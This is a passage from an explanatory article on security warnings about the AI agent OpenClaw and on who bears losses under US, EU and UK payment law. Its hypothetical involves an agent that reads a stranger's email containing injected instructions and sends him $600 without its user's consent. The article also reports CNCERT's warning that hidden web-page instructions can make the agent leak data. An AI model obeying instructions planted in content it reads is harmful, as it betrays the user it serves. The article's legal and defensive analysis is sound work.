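In March 2026, China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, warned that the personal agent OpenClaw's weak default settings and extensive access to the computer could let attackers take control. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the warning described how instructions hidden in a web page could make the agent leak sensitive information.

On 11 March the Chinese industry ministry's vulnerability database published "six dos and six don'ts", which include least privilege and strict limits on internet exposure, according to Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026). On 22 March CNCERT and an industry association issued further guidance for users, cloud providers and developers. It recommended that ordinary users install OpenClaw on dedicated devices or virtual machines, according to China Daily's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users,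 developers* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the government also told state enterprises and agencies not to install OpenClaw on office computers.

For private users, these documents are only advice. A dedicated device, like a sandbox, doesn't protect a mailbox that the owner connects to the agent. The warnings have the advantage of naming the product and the attack, and they came out months before British regulators commented on Muse. Since September 2021, China has also required companies that supply network products to report any vulnerability in those products to the ministry within two days of learning about it, whether or not anyone has exploited it.

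### Who pays when injected text makes an agent send money?

Suppose the friend pays for the dinner and asks the user for her share, $60. The user has connected her agent to her bank account and allowed it to make payments without asking her. While looking for the amount, the agent reads another email from the stranger, follows the instruction in it and sends him $600.

Under US law, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, determine whether the bank has to bear the loss. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. But the definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" the means of access, unless she has already told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised.

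The official commentary applies this exclusion to a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed. The consumer is liable for all of that person's transfers until she notifies the bank. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* says the same of AI agents. Once a consumer has given an agent her credentials to make payments, the law presumes that a transfer is authorised even if the agent does more than she intended. On this view, the user loses $600.

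She has two arguments in reply. The first relies on guidance from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator. Its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explains that a person tricked into revealing her account details hasn't "furnished" access. The stranger used fraud too, but the comparison is imperfect because he tricked the agent and never obtained her details, and she willingly gave access to a genuine product.

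Her other argument seems stronger. Software isn't a "person" under Regulation E, so the agent may be just her tool. The stranger who controlled it would then have started the transfer, much like a hacker who takes over her laptop while she is signed in to her bank, and she never furnished him with anything. The bank would answer that the relevant person is the company that runs the agent, and that she did furnish it with access. The regulation's wording supports both readings.

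If she wins, she will normally lose no more than $50, provided she reported the loss promptly. Under the CFPB's answers, the bank can't use her negligence to increase her liability.

Under EU law, the main question is whether the payer consented to the payment. The second Payment Services Directive, which has applied since January 2018, treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented in the form agreed with her bank. If she denies consenting, the bank must show that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly, and those records alone don't necessarily prove consent. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day.

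This gives the user a better starting point. She consented to pay her friend, and nothing she did expressed consent to pay a stranger. The bank's best argument is that she agreed in advance to any payment her agent submitted. That argument would fail if her agreement named the recipients and set a maximum amount, but an unlimited agreement would support it.

She could still bear the whole loss if she was grossly negligent with her security credentials, and a bank will probably argue that anyone who typed her password and PIN into an agent against the bank's terms was. The directive also requires strong authentication, tied to the exact amount and recipient, for most online payments. A €600 transfer to someone new should therefore trigger a request on her phone. If she taps "approve" without reading it, the bank has good evidence of consent.

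| How the stranger got the money | US Regulation E | EU payment rules |
|---|---|---|
| He stole her bank login from an exposed OpenClaw panel and paid himself | Unauthorised | Unauthorised, though the bank may claim gross negligence |
| Her agent had standing access and paid him without asking | Disputed, and law firms' advice favours the bank | Probably unauthorised, unless she agreed to such payments in advance |
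| She approved a request that showed his name and the amount | Probably authorised | Probably authorised |
| She had told the bank to stop the agent's payments, and it let one through | Unauthorised | Unauthorised |

If she paid by credit card, she may have other options. American law limits her liability for unauthorised use to $50 but, according to Mondaq, counts a payment as authorised if the person who made it had even apparent authority. She can still dispute some purchases on other grounds, such as when the goods never arrive. In Britain, Media Drum World reports, the consumer group Which? says it isn't yet known whether the usual card protections cover purchases through an AI platform.

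If the bank doesn't reimburse the user, she can try to recover the money from the agent's supplier. Under terms like those for Muse in the United States, she might get back at most $250 of her $600, and possibly nothing. In Britain she could argue that a supplier using reasonable skill and care would have made the agent ask before paying a new recipient.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and takes its cybersecurity into account in deciding whether it is defective. The victim doesn't have to prove that the supplier was careless. The directive covers injury, damaged property and destroyed private data, but not purely financial loss. She might have a claim if the stranger had made the agent delete her family photos, but she probably has none under this law for the stolen €600. The UK is considering a similar extension of product liability to software, according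 to El Balad.

A supplier whose agent starts payments may also need a licence. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the FCA lists payment services among the activities that may require authorisation, whatever the company calls itself. The FCA has also asked financial firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liability they would take on. A bank that refuses all such payments avoids the dispute over consent, but its customers may give their agents a card number instead, which has no built-in spending limit for the agent.
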